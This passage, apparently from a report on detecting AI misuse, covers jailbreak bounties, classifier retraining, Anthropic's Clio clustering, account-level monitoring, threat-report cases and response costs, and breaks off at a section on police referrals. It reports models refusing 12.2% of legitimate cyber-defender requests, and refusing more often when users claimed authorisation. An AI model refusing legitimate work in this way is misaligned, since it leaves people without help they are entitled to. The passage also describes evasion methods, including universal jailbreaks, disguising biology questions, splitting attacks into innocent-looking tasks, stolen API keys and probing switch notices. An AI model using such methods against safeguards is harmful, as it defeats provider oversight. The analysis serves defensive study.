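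The evidence that the final system is more robust is fairly weak, because people found so few vulnerabilities. If it were no better than the separate classifiers, we would expect people to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They had not found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme can therefore miss universal jailbreaks that more determined people find.

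### Retraining after one example

Developers will never invent every attack in advance. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how well a developer could repair a classifier after seeing only a few examples of a new jailbreak. Their method works as follows:

1. Someone identifies a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises its strategy and writes similar attacks for other harmful requests.
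3. The developer retrains the classifier on these attacks together with harmless prompts.
4. The developer resets the threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six jailbreak strategies, generating 1,000 attacks for each. They retrained Llama-Guard-2, a classifier that reads prompts before they reach the protected model. With one original example per strategy, retraining reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, averaged over three protected models. It reduced the success rate of attacks using altered versions of the strategies by 93.6%.

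Training on generated attacks worked much better than repeating the original examples in the training data. With repetition, about 12% of attacks succeeded, counting the original and altered strategies together, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used 1,000 generated attacks per strategy. Filters that searched for patterns in the text also worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on altered ones, as signatures did in intrusion detection.

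The retraining data included all six strategies, so the experiment doesn't show whether repairing a classifier against one attack weakens it against others, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues changed MTK's references. The researchers had also prepared the altered versions beforehand, so nobody was trying to defeat the retrained classifier. Defences generally do much worse against adaptive attackers than on fixed test sets.

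Above all, rapid response needs something other than the failed classifier to identify the first example of an attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a harmful reply after sending it, and in their benchmark a language model did the recognising. Self-training doesn't have this requirement, because the detector learns from its own labels. Rapid response also comes too late if a single reply is enough to cause serious harm.

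The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that some people who find new jailbreak methods keep them private so they can use them before companies fix them.

### How Anthropic finds the first example

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic planned to find new jailbreaks by running more powerful classifiers on finished conversations. These can be slower and more expensive than classifiers that have to act while the model is writing. By February 2026, however, it had lowered the priority of this monitoring for biological and chemical weapons because the results were not useful enough to act on.

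According to its risk report from that month, Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people have taken part in an average month since May 2025. It also uses outside testers and hires companies to search hidden parts of the internet. It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025. The searches of private forums had found none either, but Anthropic acknowledges that the searchers may have failed to get into the right places.

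The bounty programme and outside testers found jailbreaks. Anthropic had repaired all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. It had earlier expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten. They were available less often than that, but the slow repairs suggest that the next one to become public could remain usable for some time.

Participants in the bounty programme may test only the eight biological questions that Anthropic gives them, so they can discover new methods of attack but not harms that the company has overlooked.

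### What the classifiers cover in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic used its strongest biological and chemical classifiers on Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models, but not on less capable ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The company also exempts some users with a legitimate need, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. An attacker who stole an exempt user's access would not need a jailbreak to get past the classifiers.

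The classifiers focused on existing weapons. Anthropic chose not to extend them to every kind of help with developing new biological or chemical weapons, partly because broader blocking could hold back useful research. It considered its models too limited to pose much of that risk at the time, though with substantial uncertainty.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, also has classifiers for cyberattacks. In the model's system card, Anthropic calls them effective at detecting cyber-related use. Anthropic later published a detailed account of what they should block, which divides requests into four categories:

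| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | creating malicious software | block |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | testing a network by breaking into it | block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | fixing known flaws in code | allow |

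Much of the low-risk category, and some of the benign one, falls into what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier, and the margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This should help catch novel methods, because an unfamiliar cyber-related request may trigger the classifier even if it matches no known attack. Unusual defensive work will also cause false alarms. The account describes intended behaviour and doesn't report how often the classifiers miss an attack.

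The biological classifiers have a similar problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggers them and makes the system switch to a less capable model.

Even with a wide margin, the cyber classifiers do not cover some kinds of misuse, such as cryptocurrency theft and fraud without a cyber element. Separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. Less capable models can also have weaker protection. According to the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, also from June 2026, Anthropic gave the model cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because it was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, the company's strongest model in that field.

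OpenAI took a somewhat different approach in the systems it described in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a first classifier checks only whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject, such as biology, and if so sends it to a second classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier doesn't need to recognise a jailbreak's method, which helps when the method is new. But if an attacker disguises a biological question well enough that it no longer looks like biology, it may never reach the second classifier.

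## Searching across accounts for misuse nobody has defined

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can overlook misuse that only a series of exchanges reveals. Someone who asks an AI agent to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. The request is the same either way, so a provider can distinguish the two only by the number and pattern of the clicks. Providers therefore also search stored conversations for patterns. Because no list of harms is complete, they do this without deciding in advance which patterns count as misuse.

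### Clio

Anthropic built a system called Clio for such searches. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a large sample of conversations into a map of what people use Claude for:

1. Clio extracts features of each conversation, such as its language, its length and the task the user set. A simple program can count the turns, but a language model has to summarise the task.
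2. An embedding model converts each summary into a representation, so that similar tasks get similar lists of numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the representations into groups.
3. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones.
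5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by growth, by the share of requests Claude refused, or by how often a safety classifier raised an alarm.

Clio removes private details at several stages. The models that write the summaries and descriptions have instructions to leave them out, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model deletes descriptions that still contain private information.

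K-means starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. This reduces the total

Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*_g(i)‖²

where *x*ᵢ is the representation of summary *i* and *μ*_g(i) is the centre of its group.

An anomaly detector flags an input because few others resemble it. Clio does almost the reverse, making an activity visible when many conversations resemble each other. If 200 accounts send the same odd request, those requests may form their own cluster, which an analyst can notice even if no single request looks alarming. If only one person sends it, k-means still assigns it to a cluster, but the cluster's title describes other people's conversations.

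Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming 1,000 groups of about 100 conversations each. Five conversations about an unknown kind of harm would make up 5% of such a group, and a model titles each group based on what its conversations have in common. The researchers say Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

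### What the tests of Clio measured

People checked Clio's output on real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. The researchers also generated almost 39,000 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages and measured how often Clio assigned them to the right topic.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries of 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
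| Group titles, random conversations | 99% accurate |
| Group titles, flagged conversations | 96% accurate |
| Artificial conversations, 20 ordinary topics | 94% assigned correctly |
| Artificial conversations, 18 harmful topics | 84% assigned correctly |

Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower score on harmful topics partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or discussing such material. The results are good evidence that Clio describes common uses accurately. They are much weaker evidence that it can find new misuse, because each harmful topic had about 1,080 conversations on average, and the researchers tested the harmful conversations separately from the ordinary ones. Someone searching real traffic may have to find a few dozen harmful conversations among a million harmless ones.

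Clio found misuse on the real service. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Clio also flagged accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases. Some of the accounts had varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text.

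The researchers then used Clio to look for gaps in the safety classifiers. They took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in the autumn of 2024 and had a language model rate how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. For each group, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), and the researchers looked for classifier errors in the groups where they differed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a group asking for an extremely violent and sexual novel. They also wrongly flagged some job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

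Here the model's rating served as the correct answer. It agreed fairly well with human ratings on 200 conversations (rank correlation 0.84), but when it disagreed with a classifier, either could have been wrong. The published examples also mostly concern conduct that Anthropic's rules already covered. They show that Clio can reveal coordination and blind spots, but they don't show that it has found a kind of harm nobody had thought of. Anthropic ran Clio before the 2024 US elections, partly to look for unknown risks, and most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, which its rules forbid.

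### Summaries of what one account has done

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it expected forms of misuse it could not list beforehand. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a post from February 2025, explain how the company monitored it. Their system examines one account in depth, while Clio surveys many accounts at once:

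1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, into a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened.
2. A language model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and describes the overall pattern of use. It assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its judgement.
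3. A human reviewer reads the reports that indicate the most harm, then checks the cited interactions and a random selection of others.

Only the second step can expose a click farm, because a model that reads one interaction at a time cannot see the total number of clicks. The model has a list of known harms and an instruction to report anything else that is clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy materials and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

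That is encouraging, because a classifier trained only on the listed harms would have had no such examples. But the novelty is mild, since any large language model has been trained on a lot of text about explosives and can easily recognise the danger. Sumers and colleagues also report that, apart from known testers, the worst misuse they saw was limited advertising spam, so the attempts to buy explosives materials probably came from testers.

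Reviewers rated 96% of the interaction summaries as accurate enough to judge harm and 98% as complete enough. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not the detection rate. The team also measured how well the harm levels matched reviewers' judgements, but gives no numbers. An attacker might write text to mislead the summarising model, so Anthropic keeps the model's exact instructions secret.

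Reading one account's history helps little if the attacker uses thirty accounts, or an account that belongs to someone else. Both have happened.

### How reported cases came to light

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks and withheld the purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports roughly 30 targets and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. After its study of 832 banned accounts, which covered the period of this operation, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous attackers and extended its probes to cover behaviour typical of them.

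The method still spread. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted it, from state services to lone individuals. One attacker was a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The hacktivist switched between keys so that the requests mixed with those of the keys' owners, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. A criminal group used another company's stolen key for about three weeks. After finding the group, Anthropic added measures to detect further misuse by the same people. Anthropic does not say how it first noticed the hacktivist, and the only change it mentions for that case is that it used what it learned from each cyber operation to strengthen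 its safeguards.

The report gives more detail about influence operations, in which people manipulate public debate while hiding who is behind it. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce false political news. His program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. He generated at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, an average of three or four per account. A monitor that counted suspicious requests account by account would have found few in each, but the same rigid format recurred in all of them. Anthropic says it found the network through internal investigations, but does not say what the first clue was or when the operation began. It then built detectors for the operation's pattern of behaviour because it expected the man to return with new accounts.

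Anthropic learned of two other operations from outside tips. Investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner alerted it to an account that was writing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI supplied the lead in a Kenyan case after it noticed that people it had removed were active on its platform again. The user in Kenya had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and make them sound like spontaneous opinions. Anthropic again built detectors for the behaviour in both cases, but it does not say how long either account had been active.

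Of the nine influence operations in the report, Anthropic found seven through its own detectors or investigations and two through these tips. Anthropic does not say whether its own systems had already flagged those two. If they had not, the tips are direct evidence of misses, but only of ones that somebody else knew about. The tips also show how much one provider can learn from another, since someone OpenAI has banned may look like any other new customer to Anthropic.

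### The privacy objection

A search for unknown misuse has to include conversations from people who have given no reason for suspicion. Users tell chatbots about private and business matters, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some will find a system like Clio invasive and trust AI assistants less. They also acknowledge that such a tool could be used to undermine civil liberties.

Anthropic's main reply to privacy concerns about Clio is that analysts see descriptions of groups of conversations rather than the conversations themselves. The company tested this on a sample of 5,000 conversations, using a language model to look for anything that could identify a person or a small organisation. The model found such details in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. Clio also does not support analysis by location, and Anthropic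 takes no automatic action against an account solely because of the group it falls into. The company published Clio's design partly so that people would know it exists.

This reply is much weaker for misuse searches than for research on how people use Claude. When Anthropic searches for misuse, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check so it can act against offenders, and the results can lead back to individual accounts. The finding of no private details therefore doesn't apply to those searches. Instead, Anthropic protects users by allowing only a small number of authorised staff to see the results. The conflict between privacy and detection is hard to avoid, because a minimum group size hides small groups, and a new kind of misuse may well start with one.

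Even the fully protected descriptions have no formal privacy guarantee. Differential privacy, for example, would limit how much any one person's data could change the published result, but Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are difficult to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

### Monitoring inside the customer's own cloud

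Businesses raised a different objection. Many had contracts for zero data retention, under which Anthropic deletes their conversations immediately. That deletion also prevents Anthropic from linking requests made on different days. With Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company began keeping conversations for 30 days, arguing that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts. Stolen credentials are its clearest example because each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary by itself, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

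Customers in regulated industries generally accepted the reason for the policy but found it hard to work under. According to Help Net Security, they objected to who did the review, not to the review itself. Banks, law firms and drug companies must follow rules about who may see certain documents, and their own staff already have the necessary clearance.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise, which more than 100 customers helped design. A business can store its activity records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of that activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Any alarm goes directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to read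 anything. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November 2026. The 30-day rule still applies to individual subscribers who use the most capable models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

The arrangement works well where the customer is the victim. If someone steals a bank's key, the bank wants to know, and its security team can easily find out whether an employee sent the requests. The arrangement looks weaker when the customer is the offender, because the alarm then goes to the people responsible for the misuse, though Anthropic decides which businesses are eligible.

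It could also slow down learning about new attacks. When Anthropic's own investigators confirm a case, they can build a detector from it for every other customer. Anthropic does not say whether businesses will report confirmed cases back to it, or whether the system can connect an attacker's activity at one company with activity at another. Comparing several customers would have been the easiest way to find the hacktivist with the stolen keys. The announcement includes no detection rate or false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many more attacks the system misses because of the added privacy.

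### Why caught cases cannot give a miss rate

A provider knows how many cases it caught but not how many it missed, so it cannot calculate its detection rate. Anthropic banned 832 accounts. Its detection rate would have been 89% if it had missed 100 other offending accounts and 9% if it had missed 8,000, but the records of the banned accounts would be identical either way.

Threat reports are even less representative than a full list of bans. Anthropic says its case studies are notable and novel examples rather than typical misuse, and Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, also warns against treating them as a statistical survey. This affects how to read one of the September report's more reassuring findings, that none of the operations relied on an entirely new technique. The finding is about how attackers broke into their victims' systems, and even there the hacktivist used a previously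 undocumented flaw in website software. The finding might mean that new techniques are rare, or that Anthropic is less likely to notice the people who use them.

Checking a random sample of unflagged traffic would in principle reveal the misses, but misuse is too rare for this to be practical. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, the detector caught 82 of 100 malicious requests. Reviewers would have to read about 55,000 unflagged requests, nearly all of them legitimate, to find one of the 18 it missed.

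Comparing two methods of detection offers a partial way around this. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations. If one method finds *n*₁ offenders, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, then

estimated total = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

Suppose classifiers find 400 accounts and investigators find 200, with 100 on both lists. If the two methods work independently, the estimated total is 800. Together they found 500, so they missed about 300. But investigators often start from a classifier's alarm, and both methods probably miss the most careful attackers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Novel misuse is the kind that both methods are most likely to miss.

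A provider could learn more by planting test cases. Staff or hired testers would simulate misuse through ordinary-looking accounts without telling the people who review alarms. Since the provider would know about every planted case, it could count the misses, measure how long each case ran before anyone noticed, and check whether an alarm reached a reviewer who understood it. The tests of Clio on artificial conversations are a step in this direction, but they measured whether Clio sorted harmful topics correctly, not whether an analyst would have found them in a day's real traffic.

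A test with 30 planted operations would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers found 24 of them, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 92%. Even if they found all 30, the true miss rate could be almost 10%.

Planted cases would also measure detection only for the kinds of misuse that testers planted. Suppose a provider catches 90% of the familiar kinds and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall detection rate is 83% if a tenth of real misuse is unfamiliar, but 55% if half of it is, and the provider cannot learn that share from planted cases. People who have not seen the examples used to build the detectors should write the unfamiliar cases, because the developers would tend to invent attacks they already know how to recognise. The provider would have to keep those cases out of its training data, or write new ones for the next test.

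## What happens after an alarm: fail-safe policies and human review

An alarm prevents harm only if it leads to a response. Some responses need a person's decision, while fail-safe policies take effect automatically. From least to most severe, a provider can log the request, give a safer answer, pass the request to a less capable model, refuse it, suspend the account, or report the user to the authorities. More severe responses usually stop more misuse, but they do more damage when the alarm is false.

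### What Anthropic and OpenAI do in 2026

Logging an alarm affects a legitimate user only by reducing their privacy somewhat. But it doesn't stop misuse as it happens, and it helps only if someone later connects the record with others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists offline detection among the company's defences against cyber abuse, alongside safety classifiers and model refusals.

A safer answer leaves out details that could do damage. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT may discuss violence for historical or educational reasons but should omit instructions that someone could act on. In October, the company announced broader limits, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. It will also give users it believes to be under 18 less practical information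 about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Such limits can help with new kinds of misuse because they don't require a detector to recognise them, but they also reduce the detail available to legitimate users, such as history students.

Both companies also use fallback models, which are less capable models that answer in place of the one the user chose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers route high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to GPT-5.2, which is weaker at cyber tasks. Some versions of GPT-5.6 may take longer to answer a flagged request because of additional checks, and OpenAI lets the user retry with a faster but less capable model.

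Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out different rules for different subjects. Its table covers two recent versions of Opus.

| Subject of the flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | switches to Opus 4.8 | switches to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | no switch | switches to Opus 5 |
| Some work on building leading language models | no switch | switches to Opus 5 |
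| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | refuses | refuses |

Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less capable than Claude Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can cause a switch to a weaker model even if the user's message is harmless. The user sees a notice, and the weaker model stays selected until they change it back.

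Legitimate users deserve that notice, but an attacker can use it to learn which wording raises an alarm. Anthropic even suggests editing a blocked message before trying again. It also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, which makes probing more expensive. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It applies the charge only to subjects where its false-positive rates are lowest, because legitimate users also pay for false alarms.

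Falling back to a weaker model removes only the extra help the stronger model would have given. That help may account for most of the danger when someone wants to design a weapon, but probably very little of it when someone wants a fraudulent letter, because the weaker model can write one almost as well.

Suspension affects everything the user does, including legitimate work. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw a customer's access to certain models when suspicious cyber activity passes a set threshold. If the customer runs a service for other people, OpenAI can block an individual user of that service instead, though according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. Anthropic also bans accounts, including the 832 in its study of cyber misuse.

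In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* introduced a graded response to requests that sexualise children. ChatGPT removes the conversation, shows a warning and pauses the account for 24 hours, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, closure of the account and a report to the police. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, however, says OpenAI has set no standard length for the first suspension. Users can appeal but remain locked out in the meantime.

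### When a response is worth its cost

A provider can decide which of these responses an alarm justifies by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged request is misuse, *F* the cost of acting on a legitimate request, and *M* the cost of letting misuse through. Assume for now that the response prevents all the harm. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when

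(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, a wrongful switch to a fallback model does 1, and a wrongful suspension does 50. The fallback is worthwhile if *p*, the probability that an alarm is real, is above 1/1,001, or 0.1%. Suspension is worthwhile only if *p* is above 50/1,050, or 4.8%. In the first worked example, 90 of the detector's 10,089 daily alarms were real, or 0.9%, which is enough to justify the fallback but not suspension.

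| Response to all 10,089 alarms | Probability required | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Fallback model | 0.1% | 9,999 | 0 | 9,999 |
| Suspension | 4.8% | 499,950 | 0 | 499,950 |

Few responses prevent all the harm. If a response prevents a share *e* of it, *M* in the formula becomes *e* × *M*. A fallback that prevents half the harm therefore needs a probability of about 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

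The formula also compares each response only with doing nothing. If an available fallback prevents 90% of the harm, suspending the account instead prevents at most another 100 units and does another 49 units of harm to a legitimate user. Suspension is then better only if *p* is above 49/149, or about 33%. A good fallback therefore greatly weakens the case for harsher automatic responses.

When a miss could be catastrophic, the rule can justify acting on very weak suspicion. If *M* were a million instead of 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of misuse would be enough to trigger a fallback. Anthropic published no such calculation, but it reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It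 adds that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Under this argument, a large enough *M* can justify blocking almost anything, so the provider also has to take *F* seriously. The biology that could help someone build a weapon overlaps with the biology behind vaccines and drugs. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests but gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it now misses more of them.

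### What wrongful refusals cost defenders

A mistaken fallback to another model is often a minor nuisance. For example, Anthropic expects Opus to answer most legitimate requests that Fable 5 blocks. But users can still resent the switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers' anger when ChatGPT began moving sensitive conversations to a more cautious model.

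A refusal can do much more damage, particularly in computer security, where defenders study the same tools and weaknesses that attackers use. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) summarises a study by the security team at the AI company Scale. The team analysed 2,390 exchanges with language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live systems against professional testers. All the requests were legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them.

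| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request when it contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". The linear probes that flagged harmless questions about killing a computer process behaved similarly. Log analysis seldom needs attack-related words, which probably explains why the models never refused it.

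The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. When the researchers removed such statements from prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that the models treated a claim of authorisation as confirmation that the task was dangerous. This is plausible, but a model that accepted every such claim would be easy to fool, because an attacker can make the same claim.

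Campbell recommends that the system check authorisation separately instead of relying on claims in the prompt. Both companies have started to do this. Anthropic has verification programmes for cyber defenders and life scientists, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* lets security teams apply for more permissive models. Verification lowers *F* for verified users, but someone who needs help during an unexpected attack may not have applied beforehand. Coverage can also lag behind new models. Opus 5.5, for example, is not yet part of Anthropic's cyber programme.

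The study included no malicious requests, so it can't show how many attacks the same caution would have stopped. Its participants were students in a competition, and newer models may refuse less. Still, it shows that *F* can be substantial. If refusing a defender lets a real intrusion continue, the harm may be as great as that from helping an attacker. When *F* equals *M*, refusal is justified only if misuse is more likely than not.

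### Why the probability is hardest to know for novel misuse

An operator needs to know *p* to apply the cost rule. For familiar misuse, staff can estimate it by reviewing a sample of past alarms and counting how many were real. That count is a poor guide to novel misuse, because there are few confirmed cases and reviewers may have missed others.

The operator also doesn't know how many novel attacks arrive or what share of them the detector catches. If between one and 100 arrive each day and the detector catches between 10% and 90% of them, it raises between 0.1 and 90 true alarms a day among about 10,000 false ones, so *p* is between 0.001% and 0.9%. The 0.1% needed for a fallback lies inside that range, so the operator can't tell from the rule whether to act or do nothing.

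With 100 novel attacks a day and a detection rate of 10%, even the fallback barely breaks even. Its false alarms cause 9,999 units of loss, and the ten misses it prevents would have caused 10,000 in total.

A detector could report its own estimate of *p*, the probability that a request is misuse, but the estimate would have to be calibrated. Of the requests it gives a 70% probability, about 70% should turn out to be misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues consider calibration harder on data unlike the training data, so the estimate is likely to be least reliable for unfamiliar requests, where the operator has no other evidence.

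If the harm itself is new, nobody knows *M* either, which favours responses that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. For example, a provider can switch an unfamiliar request to a weaker model, look for similar requests in the meantime, and apologise later if the switch was a mistake.

### Ten thousand alarms and the people who read them

Reviewing 10,089 alarms at five minutes each would take about 841 hours, or a full day for 105 people working eight hours without a break. Each would read 96 alarms a day and find, on average, fewer than one real case. If all the misuse were novel and the detector caught only 10% of it, each reviewer would find about one real case every ten working days.

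Five minutes may also be too little. At OpenAI, reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, according to OpenAI.

Reviewers could easily develop alarm fatigue under these conditions, because a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect operators of powerful AI systems to need the habits of air traffic control or nuclear power stations, which are hazardous but rarely have catastrophes. They recommend research on triage, which separates trivial anomalies from dangerous ones, and on explaining how an anomaly arose.

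Triage can save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose a language model reads the 10,089 alarms first and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive 81 real alarms and about 500 false ones, which take 48 hours to review instead of 841. About 14% of the remaining alarms are real, so *p* is high enough for a suspension under the simple rule, but still too low if a good fallback is available. A provider has good reason to delay severe responses until after this kind of check.

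However, the triage model may have the same blind spots as the detector. If the detector catches ten of 100 novel cases and the triage model passes on only half of those, reviewers see five.

OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse material gives each image a risk score, which reviewers use to decide what to examine first. OpenAI reported that in early internal tests the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, according to Business Standard. Flagged images were therefore about twice as likely to contain abuse.

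The classifier examines what an image looks like instead of relying only on matches with a database of known material, so it should be able to flag images that nobody has catalogued. The published totals don't show how well it does this because they don't separate new images from known ones.

A good explanation of an alarm shortens its review. With only an anomaly score, the reviewer has to search the whole conversation for whatever was unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that detectors could help locate the source of an anomaly, and some recent designs already make this possible. Anthropic's account summaries cite the interactions behind each judgement, and Google's probes for Gemini score short runs of tokens, so they could direct a reviewer to the relevant passage. If explanations like these cut the average review from five minutes to two, daily review time would fall from 841 hours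 to 336.

Explanations can also mislead reviewers. Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2021 that language models often produced fluent explanations that were entirely made up. A reviewer who trusts such an explanation may dismiss a real attack more quickly than one who has no explanation, so reviewers should always be able to check explanations against the original text.

### Agents that ask for help

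An AI agent could reduce the review load by asking a person for help only when it is unsure. Researchers have proved that an agent can learn this way without having to make a catastrophic mistake. Over time, it performs almost as well as the mentor who answers its questions, and it asks less often. The proof assumes that a competent mentor is available whenever the agent asks, and that an action that was safe in one situation is likely to be safe in similar ones.

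A related result needs no mentor, but it makes stronger assumptions, including that the agent always has a safe default, such as doing nothing. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that has not started a task, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable.

The agent also has to detect when it needs help. Researchers tested this with CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always next to the right-hand wall, so the agent could not learn whether its goal was the coin or the wall. When the coin was somewhere else, sophisticated out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors were poor at detecting that the agent needed help. A simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level without finishing it worked better.

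Other experiments let language-model agents quit a task instead of asking for help. The researchers added an instruction that the agent could quit, and should if it couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Average safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The result is encouraging for such a small change, but an agent that quits when it notices a risk may still complete a task that an attacker has made to look harmless.

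These methods mainly address an agent's own mistakes, and misuse also raises the question of who should review a flagged action. Notebookcheck reports that with GPT-6 Astra, users of ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex must review a flagged action before anything continues, while a task running through the API stops. User review is a sensible check on an agent that has exceeded its instructions, but it is a poor check on misuse because the user wants the action. The provider or the user's employer would have to review it instead, and their reviewers may already have too many alarms to read.

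### When to call the police

A provider can reverse a suspension on appeal, but it can't take back a report to the police. OpenAI described its procedure for potential violence in April 2026:

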